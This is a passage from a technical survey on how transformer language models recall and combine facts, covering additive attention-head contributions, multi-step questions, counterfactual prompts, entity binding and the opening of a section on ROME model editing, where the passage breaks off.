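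Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a head's share of the logit could overstate its influence, as it did for the head Janiak and colleagues studied, whose output later layers erased.

It is unclear how much this pattern affects the evidence on factual recall. The researchers did not find it in GPT-2 and did not test Pythia. It was also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, whereas many of the important heads in Pythia-2.8b are in later layers. The pattern gives more reason for caution when applying the additive account to newer model families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.

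### Tracing the same fact through features

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a different method to study the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a substitute built from features, each of which responds to a more or less recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced the answer, "basketball", to which the model gave a probability of 65%.

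They found two main paths. One started at "plays" and "sport" and activated features for naming a sport, which raised the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other started at Jordan's name and activated features related to basketball, which raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". Suppressing either group of features greatly changed the logit of "basketball" but affected the other group less. This supports the idea that the two paths run mostly in parallel and combine at the answer.

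This agreement is valuable because the method does not depend on sorting heads into types. But the traces cover a single prompt, and the researchers grouped the features by hand. They also kept the model's attention fixed during the interventions, so the experiment cannot show whether the question changes which information the heads read from Jordan's name.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, one path estimates the approximate size of the sum and another determines that it ends in 5. Together they favour 95. Suppressing the features for the final digit of 36 changed the answer to 98, which has the right size but the wrong last digit. As in the divisible-by-six example, two partial results together give an answer that neither can give alone.

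### A construction with one head for each source

Two attention heads are enough to recall facts additively, as Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, prove for a one-layer network without MLPs. In their construction, a relation head reads the relation word and adds 1 to every attribute of the right type. A subject head reads the subject and subtracts 1 from every attribute that doesn't belong to it. (A third head handles other positions in the text.) Applied to the Colosseum's country, the construction gives these scores:

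| Token | Relation head | Subject head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues, the subject head raises the subject's own attributes instead of lowering all the others. The four sums would be 2, 1, 1 and 0. Each is 1 higher than in the table, so the relative probabilities of the four tokens don't change. The two versions differ only in how attributes compare with other words, such as "the". Whether a head promotes Italy or suppresses Spain can therefore depend partly on the baseline.

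Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind on artificial facts. One head learned to read the subject and another to read the relation, and their outputs closely matched the construction. Training from a different random starting point could instead produce a mechanism more like the one Nichani and colleagues describe. With 2,048 subjects instead of 256, the network still recalled every fact but its heads matched the construction poorly, so good recall is not evidence that the heads split the task in one particular way.

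The construction also shows how a model could change the way it identifies the relation without relearning any facts. In the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," only the example answers indicate that the answer should be a country. The construction handles such prompts by making the relation head read those answers and promote every attribute of the same type. The subject head has to find the last subject in the prompt, but the matrix that stores its facts stays the same.

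Training experiments fit this account. A two-layer network trained on ordinary statements of artificial facts had almost zero accuracy on prompts made only of examples. After further training on such prompts about half of the subjects, it could also answer prompts about the other half. It must have learned a new way to identify the relation and applied it to facts it had already stored.

These results show that training can produce an additive solution, but not that large models use one. A one-layer network without MLPs has no later component that could select from the heads' outputs, so it has to add them up.

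### Objections

The most detailed evidence comes from Pythia-2.8B. Chughtai and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. They found all three types of head for sports and countries in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. This supports the classification of heads, but the logit shares and ablation results are for Pythia-2.8B only. In Pythia-6.9B, some relation heads already favour the correct answer, so the two sources are less clearly separate.

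The choice of facts may also favour the additive account. Each relation has only 6 to 15 subjects, and the researchers preferred clear categories such as sports and countries. They tried to avoid answers that the model could copy from the prompt or guess from part of a name. Many of their examples involve common words, which heads tend to promote more strongly. They report that the additive account still holds for rarer words, but that individual components often have a weaker effect.

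The boundaries between head types are blurred, so a different cut-off would move heads between categories and change the logit shares, but it would not affect the finding that the heads' outputs contain contributions from both the subject and the relation words.

A more serious objection is that later MLP layers could select the answer non-linearly. An MLP neuron might activate only when the final token's vector contains both "Colosseum" and "country", and then promote Italy. Direct logit attribution would count this neuron as one more positive contribution, even though the neuron itself had combined the two sources. Beckmann cites Gupta and colleagues (2025), who describe a similar pattern in which early layers produce many candidate answers and later layers select among them. Such a mechanism is possible, since an MLP selects the requested attribute in Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer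 model.

In Pythia-2.8b, the summed MLP outputs do not favour the correct answer over others of the same kind. This is evidence against the MLP layers having a large direct effect on which of these answers the model selects, but the effect of a few selective neurons could be hard to see in a sum over all the layers. The MLP layers also have unexplained indirect effects on some relations, which might involve selection.

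Comparing four runs would test for non-linear selection more directly. One run would contain information from both sources, two would contain information from only one source, and the last would contain neither:

interaction = f(both) − f(subject only) − f(relation only) + f(neither)

Here f is Italy's logit minus that of another candidate, such as Spain. If the two sources add up, the interaction should be close to zero, apart from the effect of layer normalisation. It would be larger if a neuron responded only to the combination, or if a head read Italy from the subject only when the question asked for a country. To measure the interaction, later components would have to be free to respond in all four runs. The direct-path ablations can't measure it because they hold those components' outputs fixed, which makes the contributions add up almost automatically.

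## Questions that involve several attributes or several answers

Adding up contributions works for the Colosseum prompt because one word, Italy, clearly fits both the building and the question. Other questions are harder to answer this way. "A Nobel Prize winner born in Cluny" sets two conditions, and the most famous people who meet one don't meet the other. "Three cities in China" has many right answers, but the model must not name the same city twice. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" depends on Texas, which the prompt does not mention.

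### When a sum works as an "and"

Addition gives only a soft intersection of the candidate sets, so a candidate that strongly matches one condition can beat one that meets both. The invented scores below show how this could happen for the Cluny question if the model knows little about the right person.

| Candidate | From "Nobel Prize winner" | From "born in Cluny" | Sum | Sum minus 2 for each missed condition |
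|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The laureate from Cluny | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Someone else from Cluny | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Einstein wins the plain sum through fame alone. More generally, suppose a candidate gains between m and M for each condition it meets and nothing for a condition it misses. With n conditions, the right candidate scores at least nm, and a candidate that misses one condition scores at most (n − 1)M. Addition is certain to rank the right candidate higher only if

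nm > (n − 1)M, which means m / M > (n − 1) / n

The weakest contribution must be more than half as large as the strongest when there are two conditions, and more than three-quarters as large when there are four. Addition therefore becomes less reliable as the number of conditions grows.

A network can relax this requirement by lowering the scores of candidates that miss a condition, as the subject head does in the construction by Vasudeva and colleagues. If each missed condition lowers a candidate's score by P, the requirement becomes nm > (n − 1)M − P, which always holds when P is large enough. In the table, a penalty of 2 is enough to put the right person first.

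### Attention to each condition

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, tested such questions on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In three of their ten datasets, each question combines two conditions. The model must name a Nobel laureate born in a given city, a book by a given author from a given period, or a word with a given first and last letter. The researchers checked each condition separately, and the table shows how often the models' answers met each one.

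| Question | Condition | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | Won a Nobel Prize | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Nobel laureate | Born in the city | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| Book | By the author | 38% | 25% | 32% |
| Book | Published in the period | 11% | 8% | 16% |
| Word | Starts with the letter | 93% | 89% | 85% |
| Word | Ends with the letter | 23% | 27% | 32% |

The gap between 74% and 16% means that more than half of the 70B model's answers to the Nobel question must have been laureates born elsewhere. A sum dominated by one condition would produce this pattern. But the model may also not know of any laureate born in the city, in which case no way of combining the conditions would help. The imbalance for words is simpler to explain, because the model can choose the first letter immediately but has to plan ahead to end on the right one.

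The researchers also recorded how much attention the final token paid to the words that express each condition. They used these attention weights, one for each head in each layer, to train a simple classifier:

p(condition met) = σ(w · A + b)

Here A is the list of attention weights, w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier for the 70B model scored 0.60 for winning a Nobel Prize, 0.72 for the city of birth, 0.85 for a book's author and 0.88 for a word's first letter. Attention to a condition therefore helps predict whether the answer will meet it, though only slightly for some conditions.

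To predict whether an answer meets both conditions, the researchers multiplied the two probabilities. This enforces both conditions more strictly than adding logits, because neither probability can exceed 1, so meeting one condition perfectly cannot make up for failing the other. The researchers' classifier does this multiplication, and the experiment does not show that the model does anything similar.

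The link is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change the attention to see whether the answers would improve. One possible explanation is that a model both attends more to a familiar name and knows more about that person. In questions about basketball players, attention to the name also predicted how well known the player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65.

### Combining facts given in the prompt

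Putting all the facts in the prompt is one way to test whether a model lacks knowledge or combines facts poorly. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) did this in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, using models that accept images as well as text. The models saw up to eight cards that listed each item's properties, such as its cost, weight and colour. They had to choose two or three items that stayed within the budgets, met the colour and type requirements, and were compatible with one another.

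Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but with eight cards it chose a valid combination only 19.75% of the time. Supplying the facts as text raised the rate to 33.5%, so difficulty with images explains only part of the problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified all the target items 97.5% of the time when the prompt described their properties, but succeeded only 12.25% of the time when it had to work out the combination itself, so finding the right cards was not the main difficulty either.

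Dai and colleagues then tested groups of rules separately. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B met the colour and type rules 95.25% of the time, the numerical limits 49.5% and the compatibility rules 29.75%. With all the rules together, it succeeded 13.25% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives about 14%, so failures on the individual groups could account for most of the difficulty. The comparison is rough because removing rules also makes more combinations valid.

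This task is harder than finding a laureate from Cluny in one respect. Whether an item fits the budget depends on which other items the model chooses, so the model cannot solve the task by scoring each item separately and adding up the scores. Probes could still extract information from the model's internal vectors about which items belonged to the solution. A model can therefore represent information about the right combination without choosing it. Because the prompt supplied all the facts, these results do not show how models combine conditions on facts they have to recall.

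### Several right answers

Addition is enough to answer a question with several right answers, provided that some of the contributions are negative and depend on the answers so far. A sum cannot choose between candidates that fit equally well, but that no longer matters when all of them are right. The model only has to avoid naming the same one twice. Suppose it raises the scores of all Chinese cities, so that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou score 6, 5 and 4, and each city loses 5 once the model has named it. The model then lists them in that order.

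*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* reports similar behaviour when Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct are asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. The analysis covers only lists with three correct answers. The models produced such lists for about 70% of countries but only 10% to 15% of artists and actors, partly because the scoring required exact titles.

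There were two plausible mechanisms. Earlier answers could redirect the attention heads, so that they retrieve a different answer each time. Alternatively, the model could raise all the answers at every step and then lower the ones it has already given. The results supported the second mechanism, with different components dominating at different depths:

- In the middle layers, attention mainly copies the subject, such as "China", to the final token.
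- From the middle layers onwards, MLP layers raise all three answers, including those already in the list.
- From about layer 28 of 32, attention heads read the earlier answers and lower their scores, and MLP layers strengthen this effect.
- In the last layers, both kinds of component raise the answers again, especially those the model has not yet given.

The researchers identified the role of attention by splitting each attention layer's output by source position, much as source-token attribution does for a single head. To test how the MLP layers use the subject, they blocked the final token's attention to the subject and measured the change in the MLP outputs. The MLP layers then promoted the answers less, so they seem to use the copied subject to promote its cities, songs or films.

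This division of labour is closer to the one Lv and colleagues describe for capitals than to the one in Pythia, where subject heads often write the attributes themselves. Attention raised the answers noticeably for questions about cities, but much less for questions about songs and films.

Besides preventing repetition, earlier answers help the MLP layers promote the answers still to come. When the researchers blocked attention to the earlier answers, this promotion weakened. One possible reason is that the model had already promoted all the answers when it produced the first one, and later steps reuse the result. The model would then use "Beijing" both as an answer to avoid repeating and as a cue for other Chinese cities.

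Blocking the final token's attention to itself made the MLP layers raise the answers more, apparently to compensate. The researchers say they could not always tell an MLP layer that recalls a city from one that amplifies a city already in the residual stream. They used only one prompt wording per model and dataset. They also did not examine lists with errors, so it is unclear whether repetitions occur because the suppression fails.

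### Why chained questions need a sequence

Raising the scores of everything associated with Dallas and everything the question's words suggest may not favour Austin as the answer to "the capital of the state containing Dallas". Texas could easily come first, because it is a state and is strongly associated with Dallas. Austin is the capital of Texas, but the model may not have stored it as an attribute of Dallas.

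The question has the form

y = g(f(x))

where x is Dallas, f finds the state and g finds its capital. The model can look up the capital only once it has some representation of Texas. This takes two lookups in order, unless the model has also learned the combined fact that links Dallas to Austin directly.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these two steps in six Llama and Pythia models. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires the model to get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "the performer of". This made models less likely to succeed through a simple association between the song and Ono.

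They used a technique called Patchscopes, which decodes a vector by inserting it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe an entity. They checked whether the vector at "Imagine" produced Lennon and whether the vector at the final token produced Ono. Lennon, or the corresponding entity in other questions, appeared in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared.

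| Model | Total layers | Intermediate entity, right answers | Intermediate entity, wrong answers | Final entity, right answers | Final entity, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
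| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In every model, the intermediate entity appeared at an earlier layer on average than the final one, as a two-step process requires. The exact layers are less certain because the second prompt runs the vector through more layers, which might complete a lookup that was unfinished when the vector was extracted.

### Running out of layers

Because the lookups happen in sequence, a model that identifies Lennon late can use only the remaining layers to find his spouse, and those layers may not contain that fact. Biran and colleagues propose this as a reason models fail at chained questions even when they can answer each step separately. In four of the six models, the intermediate entity did appear later when the answer was wrong than when it was right, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier.

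A more direct test, called back-patching, in effect gives the model extra layers. The researchers take a vector from a later layer, insert it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there, so the early layers can process a vector that already contains the result of later ones. They tested this on questions that the model had got wrong despite answering both steps correctly. Back-patching at the end of "Imagine" or at the final token produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these questions.

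These figures count a question as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which one will help, so the figures don't measure how much back-patching would improve accuracy in practice. The result still shows that the model often had the necessary facts but did not apply them in the right order.

### When the intermediate answer wins

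Yu and colleagues found a related problem in questions like "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". They compared the right answer, Leopold, with two plausible wrong answers, Mozart's mother, Maria, and his wife, Constanze. Across 568 questions about people, Llama2-7B favoured the right answer in 52.3%, the equivalent of Maria in 42.4%, and the equivalent of Constanze in 5.3%.

Word order helps explain why models often answer "Maria". Because of the causal mask, the vector at "mother" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In the first case, the answer is Maria, so the later layers at that position encode her name. When the prompt asks for her spouse, attention may still copy her name to the final token.

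When the model answered wrongly, this happened around layer 28 of 32. The last few layers could use the information about Maria to raise Leopold's score, but the same information raised Maria's score more. Addition contributes to this error because the intermediate result, which is meant to be the input to another lookup, also directly raises its own score as an answer.

Back attention, the researchers' remedy, lets an early layer use vectors that later layers have already computed. The model then runs again from that early layer. The researchers added back attention to layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained only the new parameters. On a set of two-step questions, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. For the Mozart question, the new attention drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother", as intended.

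Some of this gain may come from training on the task rather than from the new connection, because the comparison was with the original models. In a small but fairer test, the researchers trained transformers from scratch to add two or three numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%, so a second pass through the same layer helped about as much as adding another layer.

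### Direct routes

Models do not always work through the intermediate step. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) compared 18 two-step tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic and translation. The prompts contained ten solved examples without intermediate answers. In the film task, for instance, each example gave only a film's title and its director's year of birth.

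When Llama 3 3B translated the antonym of a word into Spanish, the logit lens showed the English antonym before the Spanish one. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no trace of the director, even if the model got the year right. The researchers scored each example by the highest rank the intermediate answer reached. In 82% of examples, the score was either very low or fairly high, so the model seems to use two distinct methods.

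Since the logit lens can miss information, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with Patchscopes and also intervened on the vectors. Both tests supported the distinction between the two methods.

The method a model used could be partly predicted from its embeddings. For each task, the test was how closely one fixed vector t, added to the input's embedding x, could bring it to the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. The better this worked, the less often the intermediate answer appeared. Across tasks, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in how strongly the intermediate answer appeared.

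Where such a vector exists, addition could answer even a two-step question. The score of a possible answer v would be

(x + t) · u(v) = x · u(v) + t · u(v)

where u(v) is the row for v in the unembedding matrix. The first term depends only on the subject and the second only on the task, as in the additive account of a single fact. A good fit does not prove that the model computes its answer this way, but it shows how a combined fact could behave like an ordinary attribute of the subject.

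Neither method makes models reliable. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a question wrong when it can answer each step. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), but it did not improve between the 70 and 405 billion parameter versions. These models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

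### The cost of k steps

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how large a network must be to answer such questions in a single pass. Their setup has N subjects and R relations, as in their single-fact theorem, but each answer is also a subject, so a question can apply k relations in turn. The table shows how the size of three constructions grows, ignoring constant factors.

| Construction | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
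|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each step in the weights | k | k + log N + log R | NR |
| Store every possible path in the embedding | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Write down each intermediate answer | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

In the first construction, the MLP in every layer contains a full lookup table of facts, because the second step may need any fact that the first could have used. Each layer passes its result to the next. Pretrained models may lack these duplicate tables, which would explain why they have trouble when the first step happens late.

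The second construction stores the answer to every possible question about a subject in that subject's embedding. Layers then discard the paths that do not match the question. With 10 relations (R) and three steps (k), each subject has 1,000 paths. For 4,096 subjects (N), Rᵏ log N is 12,000, compared with 120 for R log N.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that a network that answers in a single pass cannot avoid such costs altogether. Let W be the number of bits in the attention and MLP weights, and D the number of bits in one token's embedding. Then

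W ≥ max(G, L) − RD

G = (R − 1) N log₂(N/e) − ND

L = p (Rᵏ (log₂ N − 1) − D)

where p is N / (2R²ᵏ), rounded down. G reflects the need to store all the facts somewhere. If the N embeddings are too small to hold them, the weights must hold the rest.

L applies even if the embeddings contain every single-step fact. A network that answers in one pass reads only the embeddings of the starting subject and the relations, so it never reads the embedding of Texas, which is not in the prompt. The information about later steps must therefore be in Dallas's own embedding or in the weights. This part of the bound has an effect only when there are very many subjects, since p is zero if N is less than 2R²ᵏ. The researchers expect the bound could be tightened for embeddings of intermediate size.

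### Writing down the intermediate steps

Once the model writes "Texas", it can look up the word's embedding, so the next step is an ordinary single-fact question. Theorem 4.4 shows that the selection mechanism for single facts is enough to answer a question of any length in this way. The embedding needs only about k extra dimensions to track the model's place in the chain.

For a pretrained model, writing the name also gives Texas its own last subject token, so subject enrichment can begin in the early layers.

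Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 2,048 subjects, with up to 16 relations and four steps. When the models learned their embeddings and wrote out intermediate answers, their accuracy was almost perfect in every configuration. Without the written answers, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations increased. With embeddings frozen at random values, the models failed in nearly all settings, even when they wrote out each step.

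The comparison favours written steps because the models that had to answer directly had only one layer, whereas the theoretical constructions for direct answers use one layer per step. The experiment therefore does not show how well a deeper network could learn to answer without written steps. Training also supplied the correct intermediate answers, so the models did not have to discover the useful steps themselves.

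Written reasoning may also improve factual recall more generally. Ravfogel and colleagues cite *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) for this effect and offer their theorem as one possible explanation. The theorem explains the benefit when the reasoning names an intermediate entity, but not why reasoning would help with a fact that takes only one step.

In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, models that could reason for up to 2,000 tokens had smaller compositionality gaps than models of the same generation that answered directly. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1 and 41% for DeepSeek-V3. For OpenAI's models, it was 18% for o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. The OpenAI comparison is hard to interpret because the company has not published how the two models differ and both can use external tools.

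## What wrong answers show about the combination

If a model reaches an answer by adding up contributions, its wrong answers should usually be words that some of the contributions favour, such as another attribute of the subject or another member of the requested class. Misfiring heads put such words near the top of the model's ranking even when it answers correctly. Researchers have also studied cases where one of these words becomes the answer. Some of these errors occur because a network is too small to store all its facts, and others because a prompt contains a falsehood, a sentence describes two people at once, or someone has edited the model's weights.

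### Too many facts for the available dimensions

In the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues, a subject's embedding has a separate block of numbers for each relation, and the MLP keeps only the requested block. If the embedding is too small, the blocks have to share dimensions. Selecting the Colosseum's city then also lets through part of its country and its building material, so the output mixes all three.

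This account predicts two kinds of error. In a gating failure, the model gives the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, such as Italy when the question asks for the city. In crowding, it gives the attribute of a subject with a similar embedding, or an attribute whose code resembles the correct attribute's code.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained one-layer networks with 24, 32 or 48 dimensions on 16 relations and 4,096 subjects. Networks of this kind had learned all the facts with 128 dimensions. Between 84% and 89% of the errors were of the predicted kinds, and gating failures alone made up 78% to 84% of errors. A subject has 15 other attributes among the 4,095 possible wrong answers, so a wrong answer chosen at random would be a gating failure only 0.37% of the time. With 48 dimensions, the networks split the probability almost evenly between the correct attribute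 and the subject's other attributes. When a network was wrong, the correct attribute had a median rank of 3.

Any overloaded network might make such errors, so the researchers compared these networks with others whose frozen, random embeddings forced them to store the facts in their weights. At the same accuracy of about 57%, gating failures made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with frozen ones. Networks with frozen embeddings also confused neighbouring subjects barely more often than chance. The pattern of errors is therefore evidence of where a network stores its facts. Even with frozen embeddings, though, the share of gating failures was about a hundred times the chance rate, perhaps because two questions about the same subject share much of their input.

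Nobody has yet tested whether errors in real language models arise this way. Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to models confusing one capital city with another, but leave the question to future work. That example looks more like crowding than like the gating failures that dominated their experiment. Their networks also differed from real models because every relation drew on the same pool of answers, so an answer's type could not rule it out. In a real model, the words "is in the country of" make countries in general more likely answers, so "Rome" is a less likely mistake.

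### A false statement in the prompt

A prompt can also supply a wrong answer that competes with the one the model has learned. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired each country with every capital except its own, which produced 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

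Pythia's training data are public, so the researchers could count how often each country and city appears in them. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave its real capital. This is consistent with two signals competing, because a model should have a stronger memory of a country that appears more often in its training data. Larger models also gave the real capital more often, first for common countries and then for rarer ones.

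Models were less likely to repeat a false city that is frequently mentioned, such as Beijing, than one that is rarely mentioned, such as Palikir. This may be because models already associate Beijing strongly with another country, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that favoured one capital over the other, measured by each head's contribution to one capital's logit minus its contribution to the other's. In Pythia-1.4b, head L15H7 favoured the real capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of prompts on which the model repeated the false city from 26% to 86.2%. It also lowered the share on which the model gave the real capital from 43% to 4%, and the effects of frequency disappeared. Strengthening the head raised the share with the real capital only to 50%.

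Because the multiplier is negative, the figures for the false city overstate the head's ordinary influence. L15H7 is also not a general truth detector. When the researchers decoded its weights, they found mainly geographical words. When they tested the same change on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements on many topics, the model gave both the true and the false answers less often and gave more answers that were neither.

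### Copying and recall in the later layers

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of facts, using 10,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

In GPT-2 small, the logits of both answers at the final token rose from layer to layer. The false answer's logit began to clearly exceed the other's after the fifth of the 12 layers. Attention layers contributed more to this gap than MLP layers did, mainly through a few heads that copied "Google" from the first sentence.

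Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of all the contributions in the opposite direction. They read mostly from "Google" and favored "Apple" by lowering the logit of "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, rather than by reading "Apple" from the position of "iPhone" as a subject head would. Their contributions to the true answer were below the average for their layers.

The difference between the two logits would not show this, because a head that adds 1 to the "Apple" logit gets the same score as one that subtracts 1 from the "Google" logit.

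The researchers next multiplied the final token's attention to the false answer by five in these two heads only. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

### The 2025 re-examinations

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam repeated these experiments. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the suppressing heads suppress the fact stated in the prompt even when it is correct. They therefore seem to counteract copying in general, not just the copying of statements the model considers false, so they help the model only when the statement is false.

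Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model recalled correctly without the false statement, but Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that GPT-2 small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After filtering the data again, they still reproduced the main results for both models.

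They also replaced "Redefine" with another word in some prompts, and in others replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer, as a share of the prompts on which it gave either the true or the false one.

| Wording | Normal model | With the two suppressing heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
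| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question instead of repeating the sentence helped about as much as strengthening the heads. Much of the false answer's advantage must therefore come from the repetition, which makes the model more likely to finish the sentence the same way again.

The 94.0% is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out questions on which the model gave some other answer. Across all 4,329 questions, strengthening the heads reduced false answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. The remaining 1,403 answers were neither. This supports the view that these heads suppress copying rather than retrieve the fact.

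The dataset also affected an earlier conclusion. Ortu and colleagues had found that the true answer was already visible at the subject's position in early layers, which looked like subject enrichment. But more than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and the answer was visible in many of these because the product's name begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator". In topics such as entertainment, where names rarely contain the answer, the signal at the subject was weak. Strengthening the two heads also worked less well for most other topics, where the model still usually gave the false answer.

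Both groups found that the important heads vary with the topic. According to Campregher and colleagues, this specialisation is stronger in larger models. Dotsinski and colleagues could not find a small set of decisive heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. More heads may influence the answer in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

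### Is the contest a sum?

The evidence partly fits a sum of opposing contributions. Some heads raise the false answer's score, other components raise the true answer's score, and suppressing heads lower the score of whatever the prompt has stated. Changing the strength of a few heads can switch the model's answer between the false one and the true one. The answers to the reworded questions also fit, because in a sum, lowering the top token's score enough makes the next-highest token the answer, whether or not it is correct.

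However, the contributions are not independent. The suppressing heads have an effect because the prompt contains something to copy, and the benefit of strengthening them depends on the wording and topic. None of these experiments measured the effects of copying and recall both separately and together to test whether they simply add up. The results are clearest in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models.

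### Attributes attached to the wrong entity

When a prompt describes several people, the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to whom. This is called binding, and it is difficult for a representation that only adds things up. Consider the sentences "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Suppose the model stored each sentence as a plain sum at the position of its object:

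x(food) = food + Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

x(drinks) = drinks + Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

The two sums are identical except for the object, because the order of addition doesn't matter. An attention head with a query for what Bob prepares would match both positions equally well, so the model could do no better than chance at choosing between them.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on 400 prompts of this kind. Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. A model could score 75% by storing one of the two bindings at each object and guessing the other, so even that score would not show that it had solved the task.

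The shared object causes the difficulty, not the facts themselves. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store each relationship at a different name.

A model could avoid the problem by using a separate direction for each combination, such as "Alice prepares". This is the same kind of logical AND that a model needs to tell Michael Jordan from other people called Michael or Jordan. It could also transform each pair differently before adding them:

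x(food) = food + A(Alice + prepares) + B(Bob + consumes)

Here A and B are two different matrices, so the sum keeps the pairs distinct. A model could instead store one relationship at "food" and the other at the full stop. The experiment does not show which method the successful models use.

There is evidence that models keep information about two entities apart in a similar way. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes on the vectors at the ends of sentences. The probes could identify the current character's trait and usually the previous character's too. The directions for the current and previous characters were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The researchers call them the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

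The model used the prior-entity slot to answer only some questions. In shorter lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", patching activations at Bob's position affected the model's answer to who came after Alice. But replacing the information about Alice's trait at that position had almost no effect on whether the model said anyone was tall, or on whom it named as tall. For those questions, the model relied on Alice's own position.

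All the attributes in these experiments came from the prompt, so the results do not directly explain errors in recalling learned facts. Bogdan and Lindsey also note that a model that reasons in writing can often get around the limitation by splitting the sentence in two.

### Edited facts that intrude elsewhere

Researchers can also create errors on purpose by changing a stored fact. Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, developed a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) that changes one matrix in a single MLP layer. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method first finds k, the vector that the matrix receives at the last token of the tower's name. It then uses an optimisation procedure to find v, an output that makes the model answer "Rome". For any input x, the edited matrix W′ gives

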